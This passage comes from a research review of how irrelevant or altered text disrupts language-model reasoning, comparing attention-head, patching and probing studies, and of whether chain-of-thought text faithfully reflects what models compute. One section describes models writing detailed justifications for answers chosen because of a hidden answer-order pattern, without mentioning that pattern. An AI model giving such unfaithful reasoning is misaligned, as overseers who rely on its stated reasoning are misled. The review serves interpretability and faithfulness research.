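A damaged model can fail in many ways, so Qu and Gomes also classified the errors. They sampled 60 failed solutions after ablating all 297 heads and 60 after ablating random ones. Two people labelled each solution without knowing which heads were off. An error counted as a planning failure only if both agreed that the model had read the problem correctly but used wrong operations or left some out. Planning failures made up 91 per cent of the errors after ablating the 297 heads and 10 per cent after ablating random ones, where most errors were misreadings or arithmetic slips. The fog-bank problem, with its answers of 398 and 5,570 minutes, came from this comparison.

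The two groups were not equally damaged. One model failed almost every problem and the other failed about one in fifty, and a badly damaged model might leave out steps whatever the cause. Nepal and colleagues give two examples that count weakly against that explanation. They asked how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 in 20 minutes. With layer 15 removed, Llama chose sensible operations but calculated 20/8 as 4, then 480/60 as 96. With layer 23 removed, Qwen calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400. Both models had lost a layer they badly needed, yet they made arithmetic errors rather than planning errors.

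So the labels are reasonable evidence that the heads in layers 23 to 36 contribute to choosing operations. But the labellers classified the errors that ablation causes, not the original NoOp errors. A model that leaves out a multiplication because its heads are ablated may be failing differently from one that subtracts five small eggs with all its heads working.

### Gemma and Qwen

Qu and Gomes repeated most of the experiments on two smaller models. The percentages for heads are in the order suppressing, promoting, random.

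| | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 80 | 42 | 48 |
| Planning layers | 22–36 | 11–27 | 23–31 |
| Operand binding | 40 | 32 | 37 |
| Points lost to NoOp clauses | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| Still correct after ablation | 47%, 6%, 98% | 27%, 0%, 82% | 0%, 23%, 91% |
| Failures corrected by doubling | 51%, 33%, 19% | 31%, 37%, 22% | 26%, 24%, 21% |

In all three models, the stages came in the same order and the patching effect fell between the end of schema abstraction and the end of planning. The depth of the stages varied a lot. Llama finished planning 45 per cent of the way through its layers, while Qwen did not start until 48 per cent.

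The results for individual heads transferred less well across models. Ablating the promoting heads did the most harm in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen ablating the suppressing heads did. Doubling worked best with the suppressing heads in Llama and the promoting heads in Gemma. In Qwen, neither group beat random heads by more than 5 points, which is less than the uncertainty on any of the three figures, so Qu and Gomes's claim that the recovery "also replicates" there seems weakly supported. Recovery by doubling is well supported only in Llama.

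They also tried the probes on PhantomWiki, a set of multi-step questions about fictional families, such as who the mother of someone's husband is. In Llama, the probes could identify relation words with 98 per cent accuracy by layer 22. Their accuracy at telling whether a name belonged to the chain of relatives stayed at chance until layer 38, then reached 59 per cent at layer 39 and 66 per cent by the last layer. The timing resembles that of operators and numbers in the maths problems, but the signal for names is weak, and Qu and Gomes present the result only as a proof of concept.

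### A rival explanation with ten heads

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the damage from irrelevant text to about ten attention heads per model, and to a different mechanism. The researchers began with simple factual prompts, such as "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is". They looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the correct answer, "Berlin", than when the sentence was absent. When they restored these heads' original outputs, the correct answer's score recovered more than when they did the same for matched control heads.

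They then stopped the ten heads from attending to irrelevant text at the last token, and tested four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths problems. This recovered 57 per cent of the accuracy lost on Yang and colleagues' GSM-DC and 59 per cent on Shi and colleagues' problems. They had chosen the heads using only the factual prompts, so they can't have tuned the choice to the maths problems.

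These figures look similar to the 51 per cent that Qu and Gomes recovered by doubling 134 heads, but they are a stricter measure. Kukreja and colleagues report the change in overall accuracy, so any problem that the intervention spoils counts against it. Their intervention is also narrower, since it removes only one source of information from each head. However, the researcher has to mark which text to ignore, whereas a model facing a NoOp clause has to judge relevance for itself.

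Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant sentence and the part that came from everything else. The first part promoted words related to "Computers" but barely changed the score of "Berlin". The score of "Berlin" fell mainly because the heads contributed less from the question itself. A head's attention weights sum to one, so any attention to irrelevant text leaves less for the question. If word problems work the same way, a model could lose a necessary step because it attends too little to the question, without treating the clause as an instruction to calculate. This explains the kiwi error less well, since the model wrote out a subtraction that only the clause could have suggested.

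Another of their results bears on Qu and Gomes's choice of heads. Restoring the outputs of all the attention heads in the middle third of a model recovered 41 to 90 per cent of the correct answer's lost score, but blocking the same heads from attending directly to the irrelevant text recovered almost none of it. Most of the disturbance must have reached the heads indirectly, through hidden states that earlier layers had changed. Qu and Gomes's head score counts only direct attention to the clause, so it would miss any damage that arrives indirectly.

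## Do other models and other disturbances fail in the same place?

Models don't seem to fail in the same place across different disturbances and studies. Studies have located the failure anywhere from the first half of a model's layers to just before its output, though some of that variation probably comes from the tests rather than the models. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) ran the same tests on three models. They altered GSM8K problems without adding irrelevant text, either by replacing the characters' names or by rewriting the numbers in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5".

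They made 677 pairs of problems, about half of each kind, and counted a flip whenever a model solved the original but failed the altered version. They then used activation patching to try to correct the first 60 flips from each model.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips, all pairs | Rescued by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 |
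| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates are surprisingly high for such small changes. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests, new names barely changed Gemma 2 9B's accuracy. Part of the explanation may be that Han and colleagues counted only changes from right to wrong. A model that is unsure of a problem may get either version right by luck, so some answers will also change from wrong to right, and the net loss of accuracy could be much smaller than the flip rates.

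### How a small change spreads through the layers

To follow a change through the model, Han and colleagues applied the logit lens to both versions of a problem at every layer. They measured how far apart the two sets of token probabilities were, using a distance that is 0 when the sets are identical. They noted the first layer at which the top-ranked tokens differed, and then how often the distance grew from one layer to the next:

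amplification index = steps at which the distance grows / all steps from the first differing layer to the last

Suppose the top tokens in a 32-layer model first differ at layer 12, and the distance grows at 13 of the remaining 20 steps. The index is then 13/20 = 0.65, regardless of how large each increase is.

Flipped problems had a slightly higher average index than stable ones in all three models (0.616 against 0.545 in Mistral, 0.548 against 0.511 in Llama, and 0.500 against 0.472 in Qwen). They also diverged about two layers earlier on average.

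Neither measure predicts failure well. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The index had an AUC of 0.679 in Mistral, 0.593 in Llama and 0.560 in Qwen. In Qwen, the first differing layer did slightly better, at 0.605.

Han and colleagues also focused on the position of the answer. If the model has written a wrong step before that position, the hidden states there reflect the mistake and don't show how it arose.

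### Does "localised" describe the model or the test?

In the patching test, Han and colleagues ran the altered problem and replaced its hidden states with those from the original, one layer at a time, at the tokens where the two versions diverged. They call a model's failures localised if patching rescues more than half of them. If patching rescues fewer than a tenth, they call the failures distributed when ablating attention rescues more problems than ablating MLPs, and entangled when ablating MLPs rescues more. By these rules, Llama's failures are localised, Mistral's are distributed and Qwen's are entangled.

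Sixty problems per model are enough to show a real difference between 43 rescues and none, but too few to tell distributed failures from entangled ones. That distinction rests on 27 rescues against 21 in Mistral and 24 against 29 in Qwen, and chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

A bigger problem is that Qwen's recovery rate of zero after patching is too low. Replacing the states at every changed token in the first layer makes the run almost the same as the original run, which the model got right, so nearly all the failures should disappear. Qu and Gomes found a full recovery when they patched the whole question in early layers. Qwen's result suggests that its patches never restored the original problem.

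Misaligned tokens could explain this. The number comes second in "$5" and first in "5 dollars", and a new name may split into more tokens than the old one, which shifts every later token. Copying the state at position 40 of one run to position 40 of the other may then overwrite the state for one word with the state for a different word. Han and colleagues don't describe how they aligned prompts of different lengths. The three models split text into tokens differently, so the same procedure could work in one model and fail in another, and whether a model's failures are classed as "localised" would then depend partly on its tokenizer.

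The ablation results are also hard to reconcile with the labels. In Qwen, patching in states from a successful run rescued no failures, yet setting a single MLP's output to zero rescued 29 of the 60, even though zeros carry no information about the right answer. But a problem counted as rescued if ablation at any of the 28 layers corrected it, and on average about two layers did. Ablating the MLP in a given layer therefore corrected about 8 per cent of the failures, and trying all 28 layers raised the total to nearly half. Han and colleagues didn't measure how many correct answers the same ablations would make wrong, so some of the rescued answers may have been so unstable that almost any disturbance would correct them.

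Zeroing one MLP also corrected 46 of Llama's 60 failures, slightly more than patching did. Han and colleagues infer that the disturbance passes through a narrow pathway in Llama, but the margin between the wrong and right answers may simply have been smaller in Llama's failures, so that a smaller change could correct them.

The same explanation fits Han and colleagues' attempts to repair the failures. Adding the average difference between original and altered hidden states corrected 12.2 per cent of Llama's failures, 7.2 per cent of Qwen's and 5.2 per cent of Mistral's. Retraining a few layers corrected similar shares. Han and colleagues take these results as support for their categories, but each category contains only one model, so any other difference between the models could be responsible for the different repair rates.

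They didn't sort the failures by type of error. A flip could come from a wrong operation, a misread number or an arithmetic slip, so the results neither support nor contradict Qu and Gomes's diagnosis of a planning failure.

### Predicting errors across kinds of rewriting

Other internal measurements predict errors much better, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, each rewritten in six ways. One kind of rewrite adds a red herring, and others rearrange the sentences. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B answered directly with a letter. When a model had answered the original question correctly, a rewrite led to a wrong answer 8.1 per cent of the time for Qwen and 7.2 per cent for Gemma.

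Hu and colleagues combined three quantities:

- Margin: how far the right option's score exceeds the best wrong option's on the original question.
- Displacement: the distance between the hidden states of the original and the rewritten question, at the last token of the prompt and the start of a short window of layers.
- Gain: the distance at the end of the window divided by the distance at the start.

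If the two states are 10 units apart at layer 52 and 15 apart at layer 54, the displacement is 10 and the gain is 1.5. An error is most likely when the model had only a narrow lead before the rewrite, the rewrite moves its state a long way, and the distance between the two states then grows.

| Predictor | AUC, Qwen3-32B | AUC, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Margin, displacement and gain | 0.953 | 0.910 |

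Hu and colleagues measured these scores on questions and kinds of rewriting that they had left out when fitting the predictor, but they chose the window of layers using the same dataset. Much of the predictor's success comes from the margin, which Han and colleagues didn't use, so knowing how sure a model was beforehand helps a lot in predicting whether a small change will alter its answer.

Gain and displacement do add information beyond the margin. For 92 of the questions, Qwen answered some rewrites correctly and others wrongly. When Hu and colleagues compared a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question, the failed one had the higher gain in 78 per cent of pairs and the larger displacement in 68 per cent. The margin is the same for both rewrites, so it can't explain these differences.

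The predictor did worse on ReClor, a test of logical reading. For Qwen, it scored 0.926, while the margin alone scored 0.956. Replacing the gain with the final distance raised the score to 0.978, but Hu and colleagues devised that version after seeing the first result, and Qwen failed only 15 rewrites in that test.

Some of the MMLU rewrites may also have changed the task. An audit that relied partly on a language model flagged three of the six kinds of rewriting for this, and every example it checked from those three kinds failed. The predictor was about as accurate on the examples that passed, so changes to the task probably don't explain its success.

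The size and growth of a displacement also don't capture its direction, and two rewrites that move the hidden state equally far can have opposite effects on the answer. For 44 questions, Hu and colleagues changed the hidden state of a failed rewrite at layer 54. They kept the size of the displacement and its gain the same, but took part of the direction from a successful rewrite of the same question. This corrected 33 of the 44 answers (75 per cent), compared with about 39 per cent for random directions.

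In a later test on new questions, replacing the attention output at layer 54 with the one from the original question corrected 13 of 27 failures. Random changes of the same size corrected none in 108 attempts. The replacement brought no clear benefit when averaged over all rewrites, including those the model had already answered correctly.

Many of these failures also depended on the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues tried four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, and none failed in all four. The model usually answers such a rewrite correctly once the options are reordered, so it would be misleading to say that the rewrite makes the model misunderstand the question.

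### Heads that favour tokens already in the context

Distractors affect plain factual questions too. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a short piece of text before a question and found that models gave higher scores to tokens from that text, even random ones, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, if the word "Promotion" comes before a question about the colour of mangoes, "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer. Such tokens usually start with probabilities between about 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context can multiply these by 10 to 100. Meaning also matters, because false statements have a stronger effect than true ones.

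To find the heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, they gave each of its 1,024 heads a trainable on-off switch. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the right answer's score and the distractor's while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this turned off 36 heads. The table shows the results on test questions.

| | No distractor | With distractor | With distractor, 36 heads off |
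|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the distractor | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,289.6 |
| Score of the distractor | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Score of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |

Switching off the heads removed most of the effect and did little harm to the model's other abilities. But the right answer had an average rank of 1.00 throughout, so the distractor caused hardly any errors on these questions. The right answer's score rose with the distractor present, probably because a sentence about another country's capital also shows what kind of answer the question needs. With unrelated or random text, the right answer's score fell slightly in most of the models.

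Niu and colleagues repeated the search for 15 kinds of fact and found sets of 30 to 110 heads. They concluded from the differences between the sets that the heads are specific to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, rather than general to the model.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, dispute this. They studied the same model with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where the distractor is true but irrelevant. They looked for the 80 heads most useful to turn off for each of 19 relations, and then for all the relations mixed together. They measured how much turning off those heads restored the gap between the right answer and the distractor. A value of 1 means the gap returned to its size without the distractor, and a higher value means it became larger than that.

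| Heads switched off | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| 80 found on mixed relations | 1.46 |
| 80 found on the same relation | 1.40 |
| 80 found on the same family of relations | 1.31 |
| 80 found on the same family, excluding the mixed set | 0.96 |
| 80 that the searches rarely found | 0.08 |

The mixed set worked at least as well as sets tailored to one relation. Zheng and Shi also point out that 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one of the single-relation searches, but about 63 would appear by chance, since there were 19 searches and each chose 80 of 1,024 heads. Better evidence is that the mixed set shared an average of 33 heads with a single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

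A weaker form of Niu and colleagues' claim holds. Heads found by searching on a single relation still worked best on that relation, slightly better than average on related ones and slightly worse than average on the rest. So some heads seem to be shared across relations, while others matter more for particular ones. Switching off the shared heads may also be safer, since it did less damage to performance on questions without distractors.

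Both teams measured the gap between the scores of the right answer and a distractor, which can grow because the distractor's score falls or because the right answer's rises. In Niu and colleagues' figures, nearly all of the change came from the distractor, whose score fell by 5 points while the right answer's rose by half a point.

### Heads that give the right answer less support

Kukreja and colleagues measured only the right answer's score, so a distractor becoming more likely doesn't count as damage if the right answer's score doesn't fall. In their running example, which asks for the capital of Germany, the relevant score is the one for "Berlin".

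| Text before the question | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

Either effect can occur without the other. The sentence about France makes "Paris" available to copy but raises the score of "Berlin", while a sentence about computers lowers that score without mentioning a capital.

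Kukreja and colleagues chose their heads with this score:

score of head h = average of (attention to the irrelevant text × fall in the head's direct contribution to the right answer)

If the contribution rises, the fall counts as zero. A head that gives 30 per cent of its attention to the irrelevant text and contributes 0.4 less to "Berlin" would score 0.12 on that prompt.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 highest-scoring heads include none of the 36 that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that a head can't have both roles. The two sets also differ in depth, with 17 of the 20 heads but only 3 of the 36 in the last third of the model.

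In Shi and colleagues' test, Mistral-7B solved 66 per cent of the problems without a distractor, 38 per cent with one, and 51 per cent when Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten such heads from attending to the distractor. Blocking the same heads recovered 49 per cent of the loss on questions about Wikipedia passages. On questions about medical abstracts, it recovered 63 or 45 per cent, depending on which test conditions the average includes. Blocking 20 heads recovered only about half as much, because the model also needs some of them to read helpful text.

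The block changes a head in two ways. The head loses what it was taking from the irrelevant text, and its attention moves to everything else. If a is the share of attention that was on the irrelevant text, then with the head's inputs held fixed:

change in output = −(part from the irrelevant text) + a / (1 − a) × (part from everything else)

With a = 0.2, the head's contribution from the rest of the prompt grows by a quarter. When Kukreja and colleagues made the two changes separately, removing the irrelevant part lowered the distractor's score the most, and strengthening the rest increased the heads' direct support for the right answer. So we can't tell from a successful block alone which of the two effects had been causing the errors.

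The pattern doesn't hold in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, a short unrelated sentence raised the right answer's score by about 0.5 on average, so there was no loss to repair. On the factual prompts, a similar block of 20 heads clearly helped the right answer with both short and long distractors in only three of the five models, and the gains were mostly small.

Kukreja and colleagues also replaced the whole hidden state at the last token with the one from a run without the distractor, and recovered 97.6 per cent of the lost accuracy on average. This result is weak evidence of where the damage occurs, because they replaced the state with only two layers left to run, and by then it nearly determines the next token.

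### What attention weights can and can't show

Attention weights are easier to collect than intervention results because a researcher only has to record them as the model runs. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used them to study reasoning models from 2025. They first added irrelevant material to 11 benchmarks. When the material resembled the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0.

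They then gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added. In one problem, the reader has a cat and a dog, and the added sentence gives a 46 per cent probability that the animals have certain weights. The model attended strongly to the irrelevant sentence far more often when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

This shows that wrong answers tend to go with heavy attention to the distractor, but not that the attention causes the errors. A model may attend to a sentence to dismiss it, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Their other results fit this possibility, since models wrote longer reasoning when the distractor was more similar to the question, as if checking whether it mattered. The order could also be reversed, because a model that has started to write about the cat's weight will naturally attend to the sentence that mentions it. Harder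 problems might also produce both more searching and more errors. Lee and colleagues didn't block attention to the distractor to see whether the answers improved.

An attention weight also measures only how much a head takes from a token, not what it takes or what effect that has. Qu and Gomes found 134 heads whose attention to an irrelevant clause made the model less likely to use it. Kukreja and colleagues used neutral filler to replace the content that their 20 heads read at the positions of the irrelevant text. The heads' total attention to those positions hardly changed, but the right answer became more likely in three of the five models, with both short and long distractors.

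### A wrong operation, a wrong token or a weaker right answer?

These studies found their effects at quite different depths.

| Disturbance | Model | Where the effect appears | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoOp clause (Qu and Gomes) | Llama-3.3-70B | Layers 22–36 of 80 | The solution gains a wrong operation |
| Rewritten question (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B | Layers 52–54 of 64 | The right option loses its lead |
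| Rewritten question (Hu and colleagues) | Gemma 4 31B | Layers 38–45 of 60 | The right option loses its lead |
| Fact about something else (Niu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 heads, 33 of them in the first two-thirds | A token from the context gains support |
| Unrelated sentence (Kukreja and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 heads, 17 of them in the last third | The right answer loses support |

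The depths aren't directly comparable, because Qu and Gomes patched a whole question before a written solution, while Hu and colleagues measured the last token before a one-letter answer, where late layers are bound to matter. But the two sets of heads both come from Llama-3.1-8B and similar factual prompts, which makes it more likely that distractors can do harm in more than one way.

Copying can't fully explain the kiwi error. The wrong total, 185, appears nowhere in the problem, so no head could have copied it. Heads that boost tokens from the context might have made "5" more likely while the model was writing its solution, but that wouldn't explain why the model subtracted it.

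Qu and Gomes's controls give a rough idea of how much copying could contribute. When Llama-3.3-70B used a chain of thought, it lost 17 points to the NoOp clause, and favouring a stray number could account for only about 4 of them. Copying may matter more in direct answering, where a neutral sentence with the same number caused most of the loss.

Weaker support for the right answer should show up more often as missing steps, but Kukreja and colleagues didn't report whether the errors their block removed were missing steps or unwanted subtractions. The effects may also combine. If reading the clause about small eggs leaves less attention for the question, the model favors the right continuation by a smaller margin, and a small increase in support for "subtract 5" could be enough to change the answer.

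One experiment could compare these effects in the same failed solutions. At the point where each solution first goes wrong, a researcher would measure the scores of the minus sign, the stray 5 and the correct continuation, once with the NoOp clause and once with a matched filler. If the model is choosing the wrong operation, the clause should raise the score of the minus sign. If the model is copying the number, the clause should raise the score of the 5 wherever the solution needs a number, including places where nothing is being subtracted. If the clause mainly weakens support for the right answer, the score of the correct continuation should fall even where the other two scores don't rise.

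## Does the written reasoning show what the model computes when it is disturbed?

Written reasoning shows part of what a model computes, but it can omit things that changed the answer. This matters for diagnosis because the obvious way to find out why a model answered 8 to the duck problem is to read its solution. Qu and Gomes relied on written solutions to find where each NoOp error began.

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It involves two separate questions. The first is whether the answer depends on the written steps. If a model has written "16 − 3 − 4 = 9", we can change the 9 to 7 and see whether it goes on to answer 14, which follows from the 7. The second is whether the steps mention everything that influenced the answer. If the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is 8, and the model answers 8 for that reason, a faithful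 solution would mention the professor.

A solution can pass one test and fail the other. The professor's remark might lead the model to write that small eggs can't be sold, and the model might then calculate 8 from that step. The answer would depend on the written reasoning, but the reasoning wouldn't mention the professor's remark.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four criteria for a faithful explanation: each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning includes every critical cause of the answer, and the reasoning is sound. The soundness criterion fits awkwardly with the others because a model can itself reason incorrectly, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, and an accurate account of that reasoning would be unsound.

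### Two tests from 2023

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning omits something that influenced their answers. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

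In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut short a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning on eight multiple-choice tests, added mistakes to it, reworded it or replaced it with dots. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When they changed the 24 per cent to 20 in the written reasoning, the model wrote 6 per cent as the result, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67.

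Having the full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no better accuracy than no reasoning at all, so the benefit didn't come just from the extra tokens. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which counts against the idea that its phrasing carries hidden information.

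A model's written reasoning may correctly describe how it reached an answer even if it would have given the same answer without writing the reasoning. For example, it could compute (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 in its hidden states and then write out the same calculation. Lanham and colleagues accept this possibility, but they see less reason to trust reasoning that has no effect on the answer.

### Bypassing, correcting or repeating an error

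Suppose a model has solved the duck problem. A researcher changes the 9 in its first step to 21, deletes everything after that step and lets the model continue. Three things can happen:

| Outcome | How the solution might continue | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 |
| Self-correction | Wait, 16 − 3 − 4 is 9, not 21. 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 |
| Error propagation | 21 × 2 = 42 | 42 |

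Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, collected 21,238 such continuations from Gemma 2 9B, using only questions the model had originally answered correctly. In GSM8K problems, they changed a number or an operation. In MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted misleading statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right.

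| Test | Accuracy before any edits | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model repeated errors more often on tests that it found harder. But GSM8K also had a different kind of edit, so Jia and Mu tried both kinds on GSM8K and on a set of multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. These are the rates of error propagation:

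| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty raised the rate for both kinds of edit. The size of the change to the number hardly mattered, since adding 1 had about the same effect as doubling the number and adding 3. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to all their results and attributed 98.8 per cent of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the kind of edit. Despite its small share, the kind of edit changed the rate by 46 percentage points on multistep arithmetic.

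The distinction between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. A language model did most of the sorting, and the share of recovered answers it classed as bypass ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on its instructions. The rate of error propagation didn't depend on those instructions, but two people who checked 500 continuations found that the rate was too high for BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, they put it at 24 per cent instead of 44, compared with 15 per cent on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the trend across the three benchmarks remains but is less steep.

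A bypass also doesn't show that the model ignores its own correct steps. Jia and Mu argue that making the model continue stops it from working out the answer from scratch, but the question is still in the prompt. The model can attend to 16, 3 and 4 and recalculate the 9, even if it would have copied the 9 from an unchanged solution.

A model's training also affects how often it repeats the error. Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma, repeated it 12 per cent of the time on GSM8K and over 60 per cent on the other two tests. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was often less accurate than Llama, but it repeated the error only 5, 3 and 17 per cent of the time, perhaps because it had learned to check its work during that training.

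Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict the outcome from Gemma's hidden states around the edit. The probes were 99.9 per cent accurate when the labels were based on keywords such as "wait", but accuracy fell to 75 per cent with better labels, about 8 points above always guessing the most common outcome. The keyword labels partly reflected which kind of edit the researchers had made, and the probes had learned to detect that. Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states almost never changed the outcome. A stronger intervention using eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had repeated the error.

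### Patching a step towards a known answer

Activation patching can test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning steps without changing the text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses chains of made-up facts for this. In an invented example, a prompt contains the facts that Tavo's guardian is Brill, Brill's rival is Senk, and Morv's rival is Dalt, followed by a question about who the rival of Tavo's guardian is. The model writes "Step 1: Brill", then "Step 2: Senk", and answers Senk.

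In another run, the prompt gives Morv as the guardian, so the model writes "Step 1: Morv". The researcher copies the hidden states at "Morv" into the original run, at the position of "Brill", and lets the model continue. If the answer depends on that step, it should now be Dalt. A patch that only damaged the computation would be unlikely to produce Dalt.

For Qwen3-4B, patches at layer 8 of 36 produced the predicted answer in 76.9 per cent of 851 attempts, compared with 11.3 per cent when applied at a random position. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran the usual behavioural test on the same problems, replacing "Brill" with "Morv" in the text. This edit produced the predicted answer 88.2 per cent of the time. The two tests disagreed in about 15 per cent of cases. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 only the patch did.

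Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing exaggerates how much the answer depends on the steps. Patching may also understate this dependence, because the model can still use "Brill" from the layers below the patch when it processes later tokens, whereas a text edit removes it from every layer. To check the method, the researchers patched the original fact in the prompt and let the model write its whole solution again. Even this worked only 83 per cent of the time. If 83 per cent is close to the most that patching can achieve, its limits could account for nearly half of the gap between the tests.

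The gap was largest on the easiest problems, which need two lookups (20 points), and fell to 7 points on those that need six. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate of patches dropped from 68 per cent with two lookups to 30 per cent with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that the weaker model's steps become decorative as problems get harder, the opposite of Jia and Mu's trend. But the success rate of text edits must have fallen steeply too, since it stayed only 9 to 19 points above that of patches. The model may have used the new name and then failed one of the remaining lookups.

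### When the model has to answer at once

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a different team from the one that built iGSM, measured confidence rather than final answers. They corrupted one step, deleted the rest and recorded how far the correct answer's score was ahead of the best wrong one:

confidence loss = (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin| × 100

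If 18 leads by 4 with the original steps and by 1 after the corruption, the loss is 75 per cent. A loss above 100 means that a wrong answer has overtaken it, and a negative loss means that the corruption increased its lead. (They first divide each margin by a constant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of this ratio.)

To keep the corruptions plausible, they kept only those that differed from the original by at most two tokens. They also capped perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, at 1.5 times the original's on GSM8K and 3.5 times on the other two tasks. Those were PrOntoQA, which asks for deductions about invented categories, and a task of naming the next closing bracket in a sequence.

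| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1% | 84.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5% | −52.5% | 12.5% |

Gemma 2 9B lost most of its confidence on GSM8K in this test, but it recovered from 96 per cent of Jia and Mu's edits to the same kind of problem. This is probably because Jia and Mu let it keep writing, so it could correct for the edits. Here it had to answer immediately, without the steps that the researchers had deleted. Some of the lost confidence may therefore come from the missing steps rather than the error.

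Gemma's negative score on PrOntoQA means that corrupted reasoning made the model more confident in the right answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues infer that it had already computed the answer and that its written steps interfered. The wording of the corruptions may also have raised its confidence. One example changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the word "No" could make "False" more likely regardless of the logic. That would raise the model's confidence on questions where "False" is correct.

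Their internal measures don't explain the differences. One compares the distances between different problems' hidden states before and after corruption, and equals 1 if the pattern of distances is unchanged. On PrOntoQA it was low for all three models (0.18 to 0.25), even though the same corruptions greatly reduced DeepSeek's confidence and increased Gemma's. Another measure divides the straight-line distance between a solution's first and last hidden states by the length of the path between them. This ratio fell steadily during Llama's solutions but barely changed during the other two models' solutions.

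They also trained probes to predict the depth of nested brackets. The probes reached 82 per cent accuracy in Gemma, even though Gemma got none of the bracket problems right. But each written step states the depth in words, so the probes may only be detecting what is stated in the text the model has just processed.

The "decay" in the title is the finding that a step's influence peaks about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through a solution and then falls. Ye, Wong and colleagues take the peak to be the step with the largest effect, so any later steps must have smaller effects. On PrOntoQA, influence peaked at the last step in two of the three models, so there was no decay.

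### Influences that the text leaves out

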